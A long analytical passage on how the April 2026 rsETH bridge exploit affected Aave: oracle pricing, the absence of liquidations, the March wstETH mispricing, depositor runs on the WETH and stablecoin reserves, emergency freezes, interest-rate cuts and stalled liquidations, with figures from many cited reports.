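The quoted price of rsETH stayed the same because the numbers used to calculate it did not change. *KelpDAO Postmortem* calls the oracle "frozen" and credits freezing it with preventing a cascade, which suggests an emergency decision, but Aave's list of its emergency measures includes no change to the oracle. By 20 April, however, Aave's contractors recognised that the old rate could persist unless Aave updated its own feed, so from then on keeping the old price was also a choice.

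### No liquidations of rsETH loans

Datum Labs, a blockchain data company, examined every Aave V3 user with rsETH collateral at 252 hourly points between 15 and 26 April. According to *KelpDAO Postmortem*, the company found no rsETH liquidations between 18 and 25 April and no loans eligible for liquidation. The attacker's loans were also ineligible, and they remained open until Aave deliberately liquidated them in May.

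Aave's emergency freeze did not prevent liquidations. It reduced the loan-to-value limit for rsETH to zero, which stopped new borrowing against it, but liquidation depends on a loan's health factor, which is calculated from the liquidation threshold. Aave stated that liquidators could still act on existing loans, but no rsETH loans were eligible.

The rsETH loans on Aave did not go through a liquidation cascade, in which forced sales reduce the price of the collateral and so force more sales. Some press accounts gave the impression that they did. For example, Whale Alert's *Kelp rsETH bridge exploit triggers mass Aave withdrawals* (2026) lists a Coinpedia article whose headline refers to a "Liquidation Cascade".

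Other borrowers and traders were also under pressure. Glassnode found that many leveraged bets on ether's price faced liquidation near $2,300, but these bets were on futures exchanges, not Aave. On lending platforms, OAK Research reports that falls in the prices of stETH, Lido's staking token, and sUSDe, a yield-bearing dollar token, pushed many loans towards liquidation. Protos' *DeFi sector in $14B meltdown as $290M rsETH hack fallout burns Aave* cites an analyst at the competing lender Spark who said that liquidations of unhealthy positions had stalled. Some other borrowers' loans had therefore probably become eligible for liquidation, but it is unclear how many liquidators closed.

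Blockworks Research wrote that the attack eventually left Aave with about $196 million in "real bad debt". That is close to the full amount the attacker borrowed on Aave, valuing the collateral at zero. Aave's own accounts still showed no bad debt from rsETH loans in late April, because no liquidator had taken any collateral and left a debt behind.

Aave's liquidation system does respond when a quoted price falls. On 5 December 2026, after ether had dropped 12.71% in 24 hours, EconoTimes' *Three Positions on Aave Liquidated, Involving 31,636 Ether (ETH)* reported that the liquidated positions involved about $44.74 million of ether.

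### Would a market price have been safer?

Using a market price for rsETH would not have stopped the attacker, who took out the loans before most of the market knew about the theft. Lido's team, which was responsible for a large rsETH position, heard about it at 18:53 UTC, 78 minutes after the forged message reached Ethereum.

It could have made a difference afterwards, because a 3.89% fall in the quoted price would have made seven of the attacker's eight loans eligible for liquidation. The discount was still only 6.04% at the end of 19 April, so for about a day the largest loan's collateral would have covered its debt, at least on paper.

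Liquidators would have had little reason to act, though, because selling any large amount of rsETH would have cost them more than the 1% bonus they stood to earn. Datum Labs concluded that liquidations would have failed even with an updated oracle. Of the most profitable liquidations it examined, 31% relied on flash loans. Borrowers must repay these within the same transaction, so a liquidator using one would have needed to sell the seized rsETH immediately.

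Using a market price for rsETH would also have put honest borrowers at risk. EarnETH had supplied about 113,200 rsETH and borrowed 111,100 WETH, more than twice the attacker's largest loan. Its health factor was about 1.035 at the normal exchange rate, so a 3.4% fall in the quoted rsETH price would have made its position eligible for liquidation.

At a discount of 3.89%, liquidators could have repaid half of EarnETH's debt, or 55,550 WETH, and received rsETH worth about 58,400 ether at its normal rate, including the bonus. If rsETH later recovered, EarnETH would have lost about 2,800 ether. Its actual loss was 143.98 ether, mostly from higher borrowing rates. But Lido's DAO also contributed 2,500 ether to the repair that made this outcome possible, so the total cost to Lido was not much below 2,800 ether.

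At the 19.21% discount, the collateral would have been worth about 97,800 ether, far less than the debt. Liquidations at that price would have left WETH depositors with bad debt from a loan that Lido later unwound.

The old price turned out to be reasonable only because others restored the backing. It also left Aave open to abuse. At the largest discount, someone could have bought rsETH normally worth 100 ether for about 81, borrowed 93 against it because Aave still valued it at 100, and kept about 12 ether by abandoning the collateral. The freeze on new rsETH borrowing prevented this. Using an internal exchange rate is therefore safe only if someone can quickly stop new loans when the rate is wrong.

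### The false price drop in March

Aave had the opposite problem on 10 March 2026, less than six weeks before the theft, when its oracle undervalued wstETH, which was sound, so liquidators seized collateral from borrowers who should have been safe.

The error came from CAPO, a system that limits how quickly the quoted exchange rate of a staking token can rise. Its purpose is to stop someone from inflating the rate and borrowing against value that does not exist. CAPO starts with a past exchange rate and its date, then adds an allowance for growth since that date. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains how an update mismatched the two:

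- The stored rate for wstETH was about 1.1572. The software tried to replace it with 1.2282, the correct rate from seven days earlier.
- A rule in the contract allowed the stored rate to rise by only 3% every three days, so it reached only 1.1919.
- The date did move to seven days earlier. CAPO therefore added just seven days of growth to a rate that was much too low, giving a maximum of about 1.1939.

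The true rate was about 1.229, so Aave undervalued wstETH by 2.85%. E-Mode loans with a health factor below 1.0288 became eligible for liquidation. Liquidators seized about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts, although wstETH had not lost any of its backing.

The loans left no bad debt, but borrowers bore the immediate cost. Liquidators made about 382 ether in profit because of the incorrect price, and another 116 ether went to liquidation bonuses and Aave's fees. Aave recovered 141.5 ether through refunds, and Chaos Labs said the DAO would need to contribute at most 345 ether to compensate users.

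Chaos Labs called the problem a configuration error and denied that the oracle's design was at fault. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) traced it to Chaos Labs' own software, which was making its first update of this kind. LlamaRisk argued that simulating the update first would have caught the error. This criticism is convincing because the 3% rule was already public and did not change.

In March, Aave quoted a false price drop of 2.85%, which led to liquidations. An error of the same size in rsETH's price would have opened the attacker's largest loan to liquidation. In April, the average rsETH token lost 15% of its backing, but Aave's quoted price for it did not change.

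The March fall shows that even a brief drop can endanger highly leveraged borrowers, but it did not test a market-price feed, because a software error caused it and wstETH was much easier to sell than rsETH. Accounts differ on how far the market price of sound staking tokens fell in April. OAK Research says stETH lost its peg, while Glassnode found no material deviation. Lido's *stETH Liquidity Held Its Ground During the KelpDAO Stress Event* reports a median price impact of 0.016% for a $1 million sale of wstETH. With a market-price feed, most wstETH loops might therefore have avoided liquidation in April, but rsETH loops would have been in danger.

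After the March error, a forum user asked whether Aave could pause liquidations when a quoted rate fell abnormally. Chaos Labs replied that a pause could interfere with CAPO, which sometimes has to hold the quoted rate below the reported one to reject manipulation. Neither CAPO nor such a pause would have caught the problem in April, because the rate did not move.

The lockbox balance fell almost to zero in a single block. A feed comparing that balance with the copies of rsETH on other networks could have revealed the shortfall almost immediately. *KelpDAO Postmortem* says that such proof-of-reserves checks remain largely theoretical for staking and restaking tokens. To prevent the attacker's loans, the check would also have had to stop new borrowing automatically, because the attacker began moving the rsETH within minutes.

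## How depositors emptied Aave's pools, and how much they withdrew

The attacker borrowed about $122 million from Aave V3 Core's WETH reserve, which had $689 million available. Other users removed almost all of the rest within two hours. By the next morning, they had also emptied Core's reserves of USDT and USDC, the two largest stablecoins (tokens that track the dollar).

### The first 29 hours

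Each hour, Glassnode recorded how many tokens in Core's reserves were not out on loan. The totals below combine its opening figure with the changes it reports.

| Time (UTC) | Available liquidity, all tokens | Main changes since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April, 17:00 | $9.77 billion | WETH makes up $689 million |
| 18 April, 18:00 | $9.64 billion | Theft at 17:35; WETH falls to $665 million |
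| 18 April, 19:00 | $8.08 billion | WETH falls to $1.5 million; USDT loses $616 million and USDC $219 million |
| 19 April, 03:00 | $6.97 billion | USDT is almost gone by 02:00 |
| 19 April, 15:00 | $6.43 billion | USDC is almost gone by 05:00; wstETH and wrapped bitcoin shrink |
| 19 April, 22:00 | $5.75 billion | wstETH loses $455 million |

Available liquidity fell by 41%. Almost 40% of the drop came between 18:00 and 19:00, when Kelp paused its contracts and Aave froze rsETH, and the decline then slowed. By the evening of 19 April, wstETH was the main asset leaving. Glassnode interprets this as larger holders reassessing their risk after the panic had passed.

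These balances do not separate withdrawals from new loans, since both reduce the available WETH. The attacker's two loans on Core came to 52,854 WETH, or $122.2 million, which is 18% of the $689 million. Other users must have removed about $565 million net. Some of them may have been borrowing, but Glassnode describes a wave of withdrawals on top of the attacker's loans.

Glassnode attributes one withdrawal of about 65,584 ether to Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain. It was worth roughly $152 million at the price in Aave's incident report, more than everything the attacker borrowed on Core.

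Many people who withdrew early seem to have wanted plain ether rather than another place to lend. The supply of WETH fell by 357,861 on 18 April as holders converted it back to ether. That was 16.8% of the supply and the largest one-day fall in Glassnode's eight years of data.

The smaller markets offer stronger evidence that depositors drained most of the liquidity. By 20 April the WETH reserves on Arbitrum, Base, Linea and Mantle were also fully lent out, and Aave reported less than $20 of idle WETH on each network. The attacker had borrowed on Arbitrum but had no loans on Base, Linea or Mantle, so other users emptied those three reserves.

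Depositors had little information while this happened. That evening, Aave wrote in its first notice in *rsETH incident* that all pools were "safe and fully operational". This was true of the contracts, but by 19:00 WETH depositors on Core could withdraw only $1.5 million in total. Later in the thread, someone who had lent ether on Base asked whether withdrawals were possible at all, and another user asked whether every deposit on Aave was lost.

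Forum members also argued over whether it was wrong to withdraw. One complained that a prominent figure in Aave's community had been the first to publicly recommend a bank run. Another replied that the attacker might have borrowed more if depositors hadn't withdrawn. The second point holds until Aave froze rsETH at 18:52, because the attacker could borrow any idle WETH before then. After the freeze, withdrawals no longer protected the pool from new rsETH loans.

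### How the run reached stablecoins

WETH ran out first, but in the same hour USDT and USDC together lost $835 million, compared with $663 million for WETH. Stablecoin users were therefore already leaving before most WETH depositors could have discovered that they couldn't withdraw. Coin Metrics' *Inside the Microstructure of Aave Lending Markets* instead describes a WETH shortage that quickly spread to stablecoins.

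Stablecoin depositors had almost no direct exposure to rsETH. In the worse of the two scenarios that Aave later modelled, their combined loss was $2,564. But they had a practical reason to hurry, because most of the money in the reserves was already out on loan. *KelpDAO Postmortem* puts utilisation on 18 April at 79.5% for USDC, which left $665 million available, and 78.6% for USDT, which left $943 million. USDT still ran out first, because users took $616 million of it in one hour.

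Depositors who could not withdraw then added to the demand by borrowing against their deposits. Suppose someone has $100,000 of WETH stuck on Aave. The deposit still counts as collateral, so with a hypothetical loan-to-value limit of 75%, the depositor can borrow $75,000 of USDT and take it off the platform. The depositor can later repay the loan and recover the WETH if withdrawals resume, or keep the $75,000 and abandon the deposit if it turns out to be worth much less.

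Such a loan protects one depositor by using up another reserve. Once enough people had borrowed USDT, USDT depositors could not withdraw either, and they had the same reason to borrow USDC against their deposits.

Glassnode puts these exit loans at about $300 million, citing CoinDesk, and describes the borrowers as stranded depositors. According to Index.vn, which retold the CoinDesk story, the figure came from an analyst known as monetsupply.eth, who measured one day's increase in borrowing with USDT as collateral. TodayOnChain's *A $300 million borrowing spike on Aave signals liquidity crunch after exploit* also describes people borrowing against their own stablecoin deposits. The figure is easy to misread as borrowing against WETH instead.

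WETH depositors probably borrowed stablecoins as well, but the $300 million does not measure how much. They could do so only until Aave froze WETH, which stopped new loans against it. Glassnode dates that freeze to 02:28 UTC on 19 April, while Aave and Galaxy Research (2026) date it to 20 April. Depositors had about seven and a half hours to borrow after the WETH reserve emptied if Glassnode is right, and more than a day if the freeze came on 20 April, though by then little USDT or USDC was left to borrow.

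*[ARFC] Improve Liquidity Buffer for USDC on Aave v3 Ethereum Core* (Liao, 2026), a proposal on Aave's forum, describes the borrowers more fully as stablecoin depositors borrowing other stablecoins, WETH depositors borrowing against whatever other collateral they had, and holders of wrapped bitcoin and other assets who wanted dollars. Liao based this on public flows and press reports and had not traced individual addresses.

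Depositors who left this way lost 10% to 25%, according to Duo Nine, a commentator quoted by Index.vn. Part of that may be the share of the deposit that a borrower has to leave as security, which the borrower could still recover later.

WETH depositors on Core could get out more cheaply by selling aWETH, their deposit receipts, to someone willing to wait. ChainCatcher reported that sellers took only a small loss, while USDT and USDC depositors had no comparable exit. Galaxy Research put the discount on aWETH at 1% to 2% on 21 April. Fluid, a competing lender, then set up a redemption service with Lido, Ether.fi and three exchange services. The service handled about $136 million in its first 48 hours at a discount of roughly 2.2%, according to The Defiant's *DeFi Still in Limbo After $290M Kelp DAO Hack*.

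The price was far worse on L2s. A depositor on Arbitrum and Base wrote in *rsETH incident* that they would lose more than half the value of their receipts by selling them on an exchange. Markets for these receipts were probably thin, and buyers had reason to fear that L2 depositors would bear most of the loss from rsETH.

### Four days at the maximum rate

Aave relies on high interest rates to end a shortage like this, but the shortage persisted even after the USDC rate climbed to its ceiling of about 14% and stayed there for four days. NYDIG, a digital asset firm, reported that rates quadrupled for institutions borrowing USDC or USDT, even those with no connection to rsETH. It also pointed out that Aave cannot call in a loan.

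A loan at 14% a year was cheap for someone using it to escape. Liao calculated that it costs about 0.27% for a week and 1.17% for a month, compared with a loss of 10% or more on leaving. Depositors were earning about 12.4%, but new ones had to accept that they might not get their money back for some time.

On 22 April the USDC reserve on Core had deposits of $1.89 billion, with less than $3 million available to withdraw. The figures in *KelpDAO Postmortem* imply that deposits were about $3.2 billion before the run. Depositors had therefore withdrawn about $1.35 billion, although only $665 million was idle when the run began. The other $690 million or so came from loan repayments, which waiting depositors withdrew as the money arrived. In the 24 hours before Liao's post, deposits and loans each shrank by about $60 million, and utilisation hardly changed.

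Galaxy Research estimated that about $5.1 billion of stablecoin deposits across Aave faced withdrawal limits. The shortage also affected people who had never used Aave directly. Kiln (2026), which offers stablecoin vaults that deposit on Aave, warned customers that withdrawals might fail or go through only in part, but said every dollar was still backed.

Liao proposed raising the maximum borrowing rate for USDC to 53.5%, mainly to attract new deposits. Depositors would have earned about 48% at full utilisation. Several forum members objected that this would punish borrowers who could not repay and could set off liquidations. Liao later conceded that borrowers were closer to liquidation than expected and the plan was not feasible.

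Both sides had a point. A 14% rate was too low to attract enough lenders during a panic, but a rate high enough to attract them would also have applied to people who had borrowed months earlier on ordinary terms.

### Why it paid to leave first

At first, withdrawing cost a depositor little more than a transaction fee and some lost interest, while any loss would fall on those who stayed:

*loss per remaining depositor = total loss ÷ deposits remaining*

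In one of Aave's scenarios, which never came about, bad debt cost the WETH reserve on Core 39,571 WETH. Deposits on 20 April were 2,577,716 WETH. If some depositors had withdrawn in full before Aave assigned the loss, the result for the others would have been:

| Share of deposits withdrawn first | WETH remaining | Loss for those who remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,577,716 | 1.5% |
| Half | 1,288,858 | 3.1% |
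| Three quarters | 644,429 | 6.1% |
| Nine tenths | 257,772 | 15.4% |

The example leaves out Umbrella, which could have covered part of the loss. It also assumes that enough borrowers repay for so many depositors to withdraw. The rsETH loops were hard to unwind, so the withdrawals in the last rows are unlikely, but the loss for each remaining depositor rises with every withdrawal.

Leaving could make sense even for a depositor who thought a loss unlikely. If a depositor with 100 WETH sees a 10% chance that Core will bear this loss, the expected loss from staying is 0.15 WETH, assuming nobody else leaves. A week's interest at 2% a year is only 0.04 WETH, and the rate would have to be about 8% to cover the expected loss. If the depositor expects half of the others to leave first, the expected loss doubles and 8% is no longer enough.

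The discount on aWETH was in line with this arithmetic. In that scenario, once about 30% of the deposits have left, selling at a 2.2% loss is no worse than staying. Selling also gave depositors certainty and immediate access to their money, so a depositor who expected to lose less by staying might still have sold.

A forum member made the same argument to Aave after it reopened the WETH reserve on Core to new deposits. They wrote that each withdrawal left the remaining depositors with a larger share of the bad debt, giving them more reason to withdraw too. They added that professionals used bots to watch for repayments and withdraw the money immediately, while ordinary depositors had no such tools. Aave keeps no queue, so when all of a reserve's available funds have been withdrawn or borrowed, whoever reacts fastest to a repayment withdraws first.

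### Measured freezes and simulated runs

*AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) uses the April run to test a design for a bank whose customers are AI agents, programs that pay for data and services on their owners' behalf. The bank would keep some deposits in reserve and earn interest on the rest in Aave's USDC market on Ethereum. The paper contains historical data on that market and simulations of the hypothetical bank.

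In the historical data, available USDC fell from $534 million on 18 April to less than $25,000 on 19–22 April. Liao's figure for 22 April was higher, at just under $3 million, probably because the readings come from different times of day, but either amount was negligible for a reserve of $1.89 billion. The interest rate for depositors reached 12.6%, the most that Aave's formula allowed.

The April freeze affected 14 stablecoin pools on seven blockchains. Xiang and colleagues counted 46 freezes since 2022 among the 64 lending pools they examined. April's run was unusually large, but depositors had found stablecoin pools empty many times before.

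The first simulation estimated what would have happened to agents that needed to make payments during the freeze. It covered 1,000 agents from 18 April to 2 May, with assumed withdrawals of 10% or 25% of deposits in the first 24 hours.

| Where the agents keep their money | Payments that fail, 10% withdrawn | Payments that fail, 25% withdrawn | Yearly return in normal times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it on Aave | 6.5% | 8.9% | 4.71% |
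| Bank with a 10% reserve | 0.4% | 3.9% | 4.24% |
| Bank with a 30% reserve | 0% | 0% | 3.30% |

The failure rates are shares of the value of all payments. In this model, each additional 10 percentage points of reserve lowers the return by about 0.47 points. The results depend on invented payment patterns, and the simulated bank could use all of the liquidity left in Aave's pool. When Xiang and colleagues limited it to 1% of that liquidity, some payments failed even with a 30% reserve.

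In a second simulation, Xiang and colleagues modeled a bank that had lost part of its assets. They assumed that a typical automated depositor reacts within a minute and a typical human within six hours. The automated depositors claimed the whole reserve in 27 seconds. Humans alone took 2.6 hours, less than the typical six because the reserve covered only part of the deposits, so the quickest depositors could empty it.

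Aave's WETH reserve ran out 1.4 hours after the theft, which is between the two simulated times. We can't infer from this how many depositors used bots, because the simulated times depend on assumptions about how depositors react, and a few very large withdrawals made a big difference on Aave.

Xiang and colleagues also proved that paying early depositors in full concentrates the loss on the rest, as in the WETH example. With a 5% loss, the remaining depositors recover 90% of their money if half of all claims have already been paid in full, and 50% if nine tenths have.

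Their remedy is to reduce every payout as soon as the bank's assets no longer cover its deposits. With a 5% loss, everyone would receive 95% of their deposit, and nobody would gain by withdrawing early. This works only if the bank recognises the loss promptly. In their model, a 30-minute delay reduced what human depositors recovered from 95% to 90.2%, no better than without the rule.

That condition would have been a serious obstacle in April. Aave's oracle kept valuing rsETH at its old rate, so early depositors would still have received full payment under a rule based on Aave's prices. Somebody would have had to recognise the loss some other way, within minutes, before Kelp had decided who would bear it.

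### Why the counts range from $5 billion to $16 billion

Reports of the money that left Aave in the first week differ by a factor of three, mainly because they count different things:

| Amount | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion | Ether and WETH leaving Aave | To the morning of Sunday, 19 April |
| More than $6 billion | Assets of all kinds leaving Aave | About the first 24 hours |
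| $8.45 billion | Fall in total value locked | Two days |
| $15.1 billion | Fall in deposits | Three and a half days |
| $16.4 billion | Fall in deposits | Somewhat longer |

The $5.4 billion figure comes from Galaxy Research. It can exceed the $689 million of WETH that was available on Core because money can pass through a reserve many times. When a borrower repays 1,000 WETH and a depositor withdraws it, total withdrawals rise by 1,000 WETH but the idle balance is unchanged. The figure may also include other markets and other forms of ether, and Galaxy Research does not break it down. For both reasons, it does not show how much idle WETH on Core fell.

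ChainCatcher and Index.vn both give the second figure, more than $6 billion. The third is again from Galaxy Research, which reported that Aave's total value locked (TVL) fell from $26.4 billion to $17.9 billion. That drop is probably the source of the widely repeated claim that about $9 billion left in two days.

*Aave Hit by $15B Outflows* (Oramas, 2026) reports that deposits fell by $15.1 billion, but it gives a starting level of $48.5 billion and a final level of $30.7 billion, a difference of $17.8 billion. The starting figure is probably a typo for $45.8 billion, which would match the reported fall exactly. AMBCrypto later put the decline at $16.4 billion, from $45.6 billion to $29.2 billion.

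TVL for a lending platform is normally deposits minus loans, so deposits can fall much further than TVL when users unwind loops. Suppose WETH depositors have supplied 1,000 ether to Aave, and a looper who started with 100 ether has deposited wstETH worth 1,000 ether and owes 900 ether of WETH. The looper closes the position by selling wstETH worth 900 ether, repaying the debt and withdrawing the rest. Total deposits fall from 2,000 ether to 1,000, while TVL falls only from 1,100 to 1,000.

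| In ether | Deposits | Loans | TVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2,000 | 900 | 1,100 |
| After the looper leaves | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| After WETH depositors withdraw the 900 repaid | 100 | 0 | 100 |

When the looper leaves, deposits fall by 1,000 ether, but TVL falls by only 100, which is the looper's own money. The other 900 was borrowed ether that was included twice in the deposit total, once as somebody's WETH deposit and once as the looper's wstETH. If waiting depositors then withdraw the repaid WETH, both measures fall by another 900.

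Loopers had good reason to leave that week. Coin Metrics calculated that they had been earning about 4% from staking while paying about 2.3% to borrow WETH. When the borrowing rate rose to 8.7%, they lost 4.7% a year on each borrowed ether instead of earning 1.7%. At ten times leverage, that is a loss of about 38% a year on the looper's own money, or 0.7% a week. Loopers holding wstETH could sell enough of it to close their positions, but those holding rsETH mostly could not, so they had to keep paying until Aave lowered the rate.

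Deposits fell by $6.65 billion more than TVL. That difference is only a rough estimate of the fall in outstanding loans, because the two counts cover different days. It suggests that borrowers repaid several billion dollars while depositors were complaining that no one would repay. Other depositors quickly withdrew much of that money.

Exit loans, by contrast, reduce TVL without changing deposits. Someone who borrows $75,000 against a trapped deposit lowers TVL by $75,000. The attack itself slightly raised Aave's TVL, measured at Aave's own prices, because the attacker deposited rsETH worth $221 million and borrowed $193 million.

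TVL therefore better measures how much money left, while the fall in deposits better measures how much Aave's lending business shrank. Available liquidity is similar to TVL, but Glassnode's $4.02 billion drop covers only Core and ends after 29 hours. Glassnode's opening total of $9.77 billion is also surprisingly low next to Aave's TVL of $26.4 billion, given that Core had about 80% of all outstanding loans, so the series may leave out some tokens.

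Falling prices account for part of every decline measured in dollars. LayerZero's valuation of the stolen rsETH implies an ether price of about $2,340 at the time of the theft, and Presto Labs put it at $2,262 two days later, a little over 3% lower. Even if Aave had held only ether, this would explain only about $0.9 billion of the $8.45 billion drop in TVL. The AAVE token fell further, from about $115 to $90, which explains most of the 25% drop in the dollar value of AAVE available on Core. The number of tokens available fell by only about 4%.

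## Freezes, interest-rate cuts and blocked liquidations

Two bodies could change Aave's settings during the run without a full vote of AAVE holders. The Protocol Guardian can freeze markets in an emergency, and the Risk Steward can adjust interest rates and some other risk settings. Neither could recall the attacker's loans or refill the pools, so their measures mostly limited what other users could do.

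| Time (UTC) | Measure | Markets |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April, 18:52 | Guardian freezes rsETH and wrsETH | All 11 V3 markets that list them |
| 19 April, 02:28 | Guardian freezes WETH | Core, Prime, Arbitrum, Base, Mantle, Linea |
| 19 April, about 14:30 | Risk Steward cuts WETH borrowing rates | Arbitrum, Base, Mantle, Linea |
| 20 April, about 05:00 | Risk Steward cuts WETH borrowing rates | Core |
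| 21 April | Guardian unfreezes WETH | Core, Prime |
| By 24 April | Aave pauses rsETH | Ethereum, Arbitrum, Base, Mantle, Linea |
| Between 8 and 12 May | Guardian unfreezes WETH | Arbitrum, Base, Mantle, Linea |
| 18 May | Risk Steward restores the old WETH rates | Core, Arbitrum, Base, Mantle, Linea |

### The rsETH freeze

The first freeze came 77 minutes after the theft. It stopped new rsETH deposits and set the loan-to-value limit to zero, which stopped new loans against the token. It did not stop repayments or liquidations. On V4, the newest version of the platform, a separate Protocol Security Council applied equivalent limits.

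By then, the attacker had finished borrowing. BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026) traces one more attempt, at 18:30, to move 3,576 rsETH to Arbitrum, but the transfer failed. At the E-Mode limit, those tokens would have supported another loan of roughly 3,560 WETH.

Users in *rsETH incident — 2026-04-18* complained that the Guardian could only act at human speed. One wanted software that would automatically freeze a market when it detected an attack. Another suggested limiting how much of a token users could borrow in a given period, to give the Guardian time to respond. This limit would work even before anyone recognised the theft, but it would also slow down honest borrowers who need large loans.

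### When Aave froze WETH

Glassnode dates the second freeze to 19 April, and posts on Aave's forum support that date. Aave's incident report, BlockSec and The Defiant give 20 April.

The incident report's date for the WETH freeze is almost certainly off by a day. The freeze notice is the third post in the incident thread, and Pablo (2026), in *rsETH incident — 2026-04-18*, wrote the 26th at 11:35 on 19 April. Even if that is local time in the westernmost time zone, it was still 19 April in UTC. The first rate-cut notice also comes after the freeze notice, and Aave itself dates that cut to the afternoon of 19 April.

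WETH depositors therefore had about seven and a half hours to borrow against their trapped deposits. On Core, they could borrow up to 80.5% of a deposit's value in stablecoins before the freeze and nothing afterwards. Aave said it intended the freeze to keep the stress from spreading to other reserves. But USDT had almost run out by then, and USDC followed within hours, so the freeze came too late to save either pool.

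BlockSec gives a different justification, arguing that someone could otherwise have deposited more rsETH on other networks and borrowed the remaining WETH. This is unconvincing because the first freeze had already blocked such loans everywhere.

The WETH freeze stopped new WETH deposits, which Glassnode identifies as the main way the pool could have refilled. It did not ban withdrawals, although many users thought it did, and The Defiant's *Aave Partially Unfreezes WETH After Kelp Bridge Exploit* also describes users as unable to withdraw since the freeze. Users had been unable to withdraw since the previous evening, because the pool had no idle WETH left.

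A forum member who replied to Aave called the freeze a zero-sum game between people who had lent ether and people who had lent other assets. Ether lenders lost their last way to exit, and the others gained some protection from exit loans. The freeze affected existing borrowers less because it left the liquidation threshold unchanged, as the rsETH freeze did.

### How much the rate cuts helped borrowers

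With every WETH on loan, borrowers were paying the maximum rate. The Risk Steward cut it first on the L2s and then on Core. LlamaRisk listed the old and new settings when it proposed reversing the cuts in May:

| Market | Slope 1 | Slope 2 | Rate at full utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum, Base, Mantle | 2.5% → 1.5% | 8% → 1.5% | 10.5% → 3% |
| Linea | 2.5% → 1.5% | 6% → 1.5% | 8.5% → 3% |
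| Core | 2.35% → 2% | 6% → 3% | 8.35% → 5% |

On Core, the Risk Steward also raised the optimum utilisation from 92% to 94%. *rsETH incident — 2026-04-18* states that the L2 cut was meant to keep leveraged positions viable.

Suppose a looper has rsETH worth 1,000 ether and a health factor of 1.03. With a liquidation threshold of 95%, the debt is 922 WETH:

*debt = 1,000 × 0.95 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 922*

The loan becomes eligible for liquidation when the debt reaches 950 WETH, or later if the quoted value of rsETH also grows. With continuous compounding, the time this takes is:

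*years = ln(1.03) ÷ (borrowing rate − growth in rsETH's quoted value)*

On the day of the theft, *Reduce wETH Slope1* (TokenLogic, 2026) put the yield on rsETH at 2.5%. The table gives results with and without that yield. The last column assumes the yield continues and uses simple interest.

| Borrowing rate | Time to liquidation, no growth | Time to liquidation, 2.5% growth | Yearly loss on the looper's own 78 ether |
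|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% (three L2s, before) | 103 days | 135 days | 92.5% |
| 8.35% (Core, before) | 129 days | 184 days | 67.0% |
| 5% (Core, after) | 216 days | 14 months | 27.2% |
| 3% (L2s, after) | 360 days | almost 6 years | 3.4% |

Interest was therefore not about to push these loans into liquidation. Even a looper with a health factor of 1.01 had about five weeks before liquidation at 10.5% interest, assuming no growth in the collateral's value. The more immediate problem was that, at the old L2 rate, the looper in the example was losing 1.8% of the original stake every week on a position that was almost impossible to close.

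### Did low rates prolong the shortage?

When the L2 cut was announced, one user pointed out that it would make liquidity even harder to get. Aave relies on high rates to end such shortages, and the cuts weakened that incentive. According to LlamaRisk, the second slope for WETH on Core had once been 20%. It was 6% at the time of the theft and 3% two days later.

The counterargument is that a high rate works only on borrowers who can repay, which most rsETH loopers could not do. In February 2026, during an earlier ether shortage, Chaos Labs had also proposed temporary relief for WETH borrowers, saying that higher rates had a limited effect on demand.

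But other WETH borrowers held wstETH or Ether.fi's weETH, which were much easier to sell. TokenLogic put their yields at 2.40% and 2.64%. At a 10.5% borrowing rate, a wstETH looper lost about 8% a year on each borrowed ether, a strong reason to close the position. At 3%, the loss was only 0.6%. Loopers on Core had more incentive to repay after the cut there, since those holding wstETH still lost 2.6%.

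The low rate's effect on new deposits is less clear. On the L2s, WETH deposits were frozen until May, so the low rate discouraged some repayments but could not have reduced deposits before then. On Core, it could also discourage depositors once Aave reopened the reserve on 21 April.

Spark presented the shortage as a vindication of its decision to keep a higher maximum rate for ether on its SparkLend platform. Its strategy director, known as monetsupply.eth, said in BroadChain's *Spark:因Aave流动性枯竭,ETH下跌15-20%或致大量坏账累积* that the policy had lost Spark a lot of business over the past year, but that users could still withdraw ether. SparkLend had also removed rsETH before the theft, so comparing it with Aave doesn't isolate the effect of interest rates.

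By 18 May, WETH utilisation had fallen to 65.6% on Arbitrum, 78.6% on Base and 67.7% on Linea, all with the 3% rate ceiling still in place. It was still 100% on Mantle. Low rates had not prevented a recovery on the first three networks, though much of the repair had taken place by then.

LlamaRisk then restored the old rates, arguing that a return to 10.5% on Mantle would attract deposits and prompt repayments. Critics had made the same argument in April, but borrowers could now redeem rsETH and use the proceeds to repay. In April, it might have been better to cut rates only for borrowers with rsETH collateral, but the Risk Steward could not do this by changing the two slopes because Aave's formula sets one rate for everyone who borrows from a reserve.

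### Why liquidations stall when a pool is empty

Full utilisation also made it harder to liquidate ordinary loans secured by WETH. Suppose a borrower on Core has deposited WETH worth $10,000 and borrowed $8,050 of USDC, the most allowed before the freeze. If ether falls a little more than 3%, the loan can be liquidated. A liquidator who repays $4,000 of the debt is entitled to $4,200 of the collateral, including the 5% bonus.

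Normally, the liquidator withdraws the WETH, sells it and keeps about $200. But the borrower's collateral is a deposit in the WETH reserve, and other users have borrowed all the WETH in it, so the contract can give the liquidator only aWETH, the deposit receipt. The liquidator must either wait for somebody to repay WETH, as every other depositor must, or sell the aWETH at a discount.

At the 2% discount common on Core, the liquidator in the example would still make $116. The profit disappears once the discount reaches about 4.8%:

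*1 − (1 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 4.8%*

On the L2s, some depositors were initially offered less than half the value of their receipts, a price no liquidator would have accepted. Prices then improved quickly. A depositor in *rsETH incident — 2026-04-18* reported selling L2 receipts in about an hour at a discount of less than $20 per ether, after a day of far worse prices. They used a limit order, which fills only at a chosen price or better, and thought this worked best for 1 to 10 ether.

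On Core, liquidators could still make a profit by selling aWETH. Loops that owed WETH against wstETH could also be liquidated, because the liquidator repays WETH into the empty pool and takes wstETH, which was still available on Core. BlockSec's statement that liquidation was "effectively paralysed" is therefore too strong for Core and does not apply to these loops. By contrast, Aave concluded in its incident report that its liquidation system had functioned as designed throughout, though it also warned there that liquidations would slow down.

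### What a fall in ether's price could have cost

On 20 April, users of the five markets with empty WETH reserves had $4.87 billion of WETH collateral and owed $2.87 billion in stablecoins and other assets that do not follow ether's price. Aave estimated how much of this debt would become eligible for liquidation if ether fell, and how much bad debt would remain after liquidators took their bonus:

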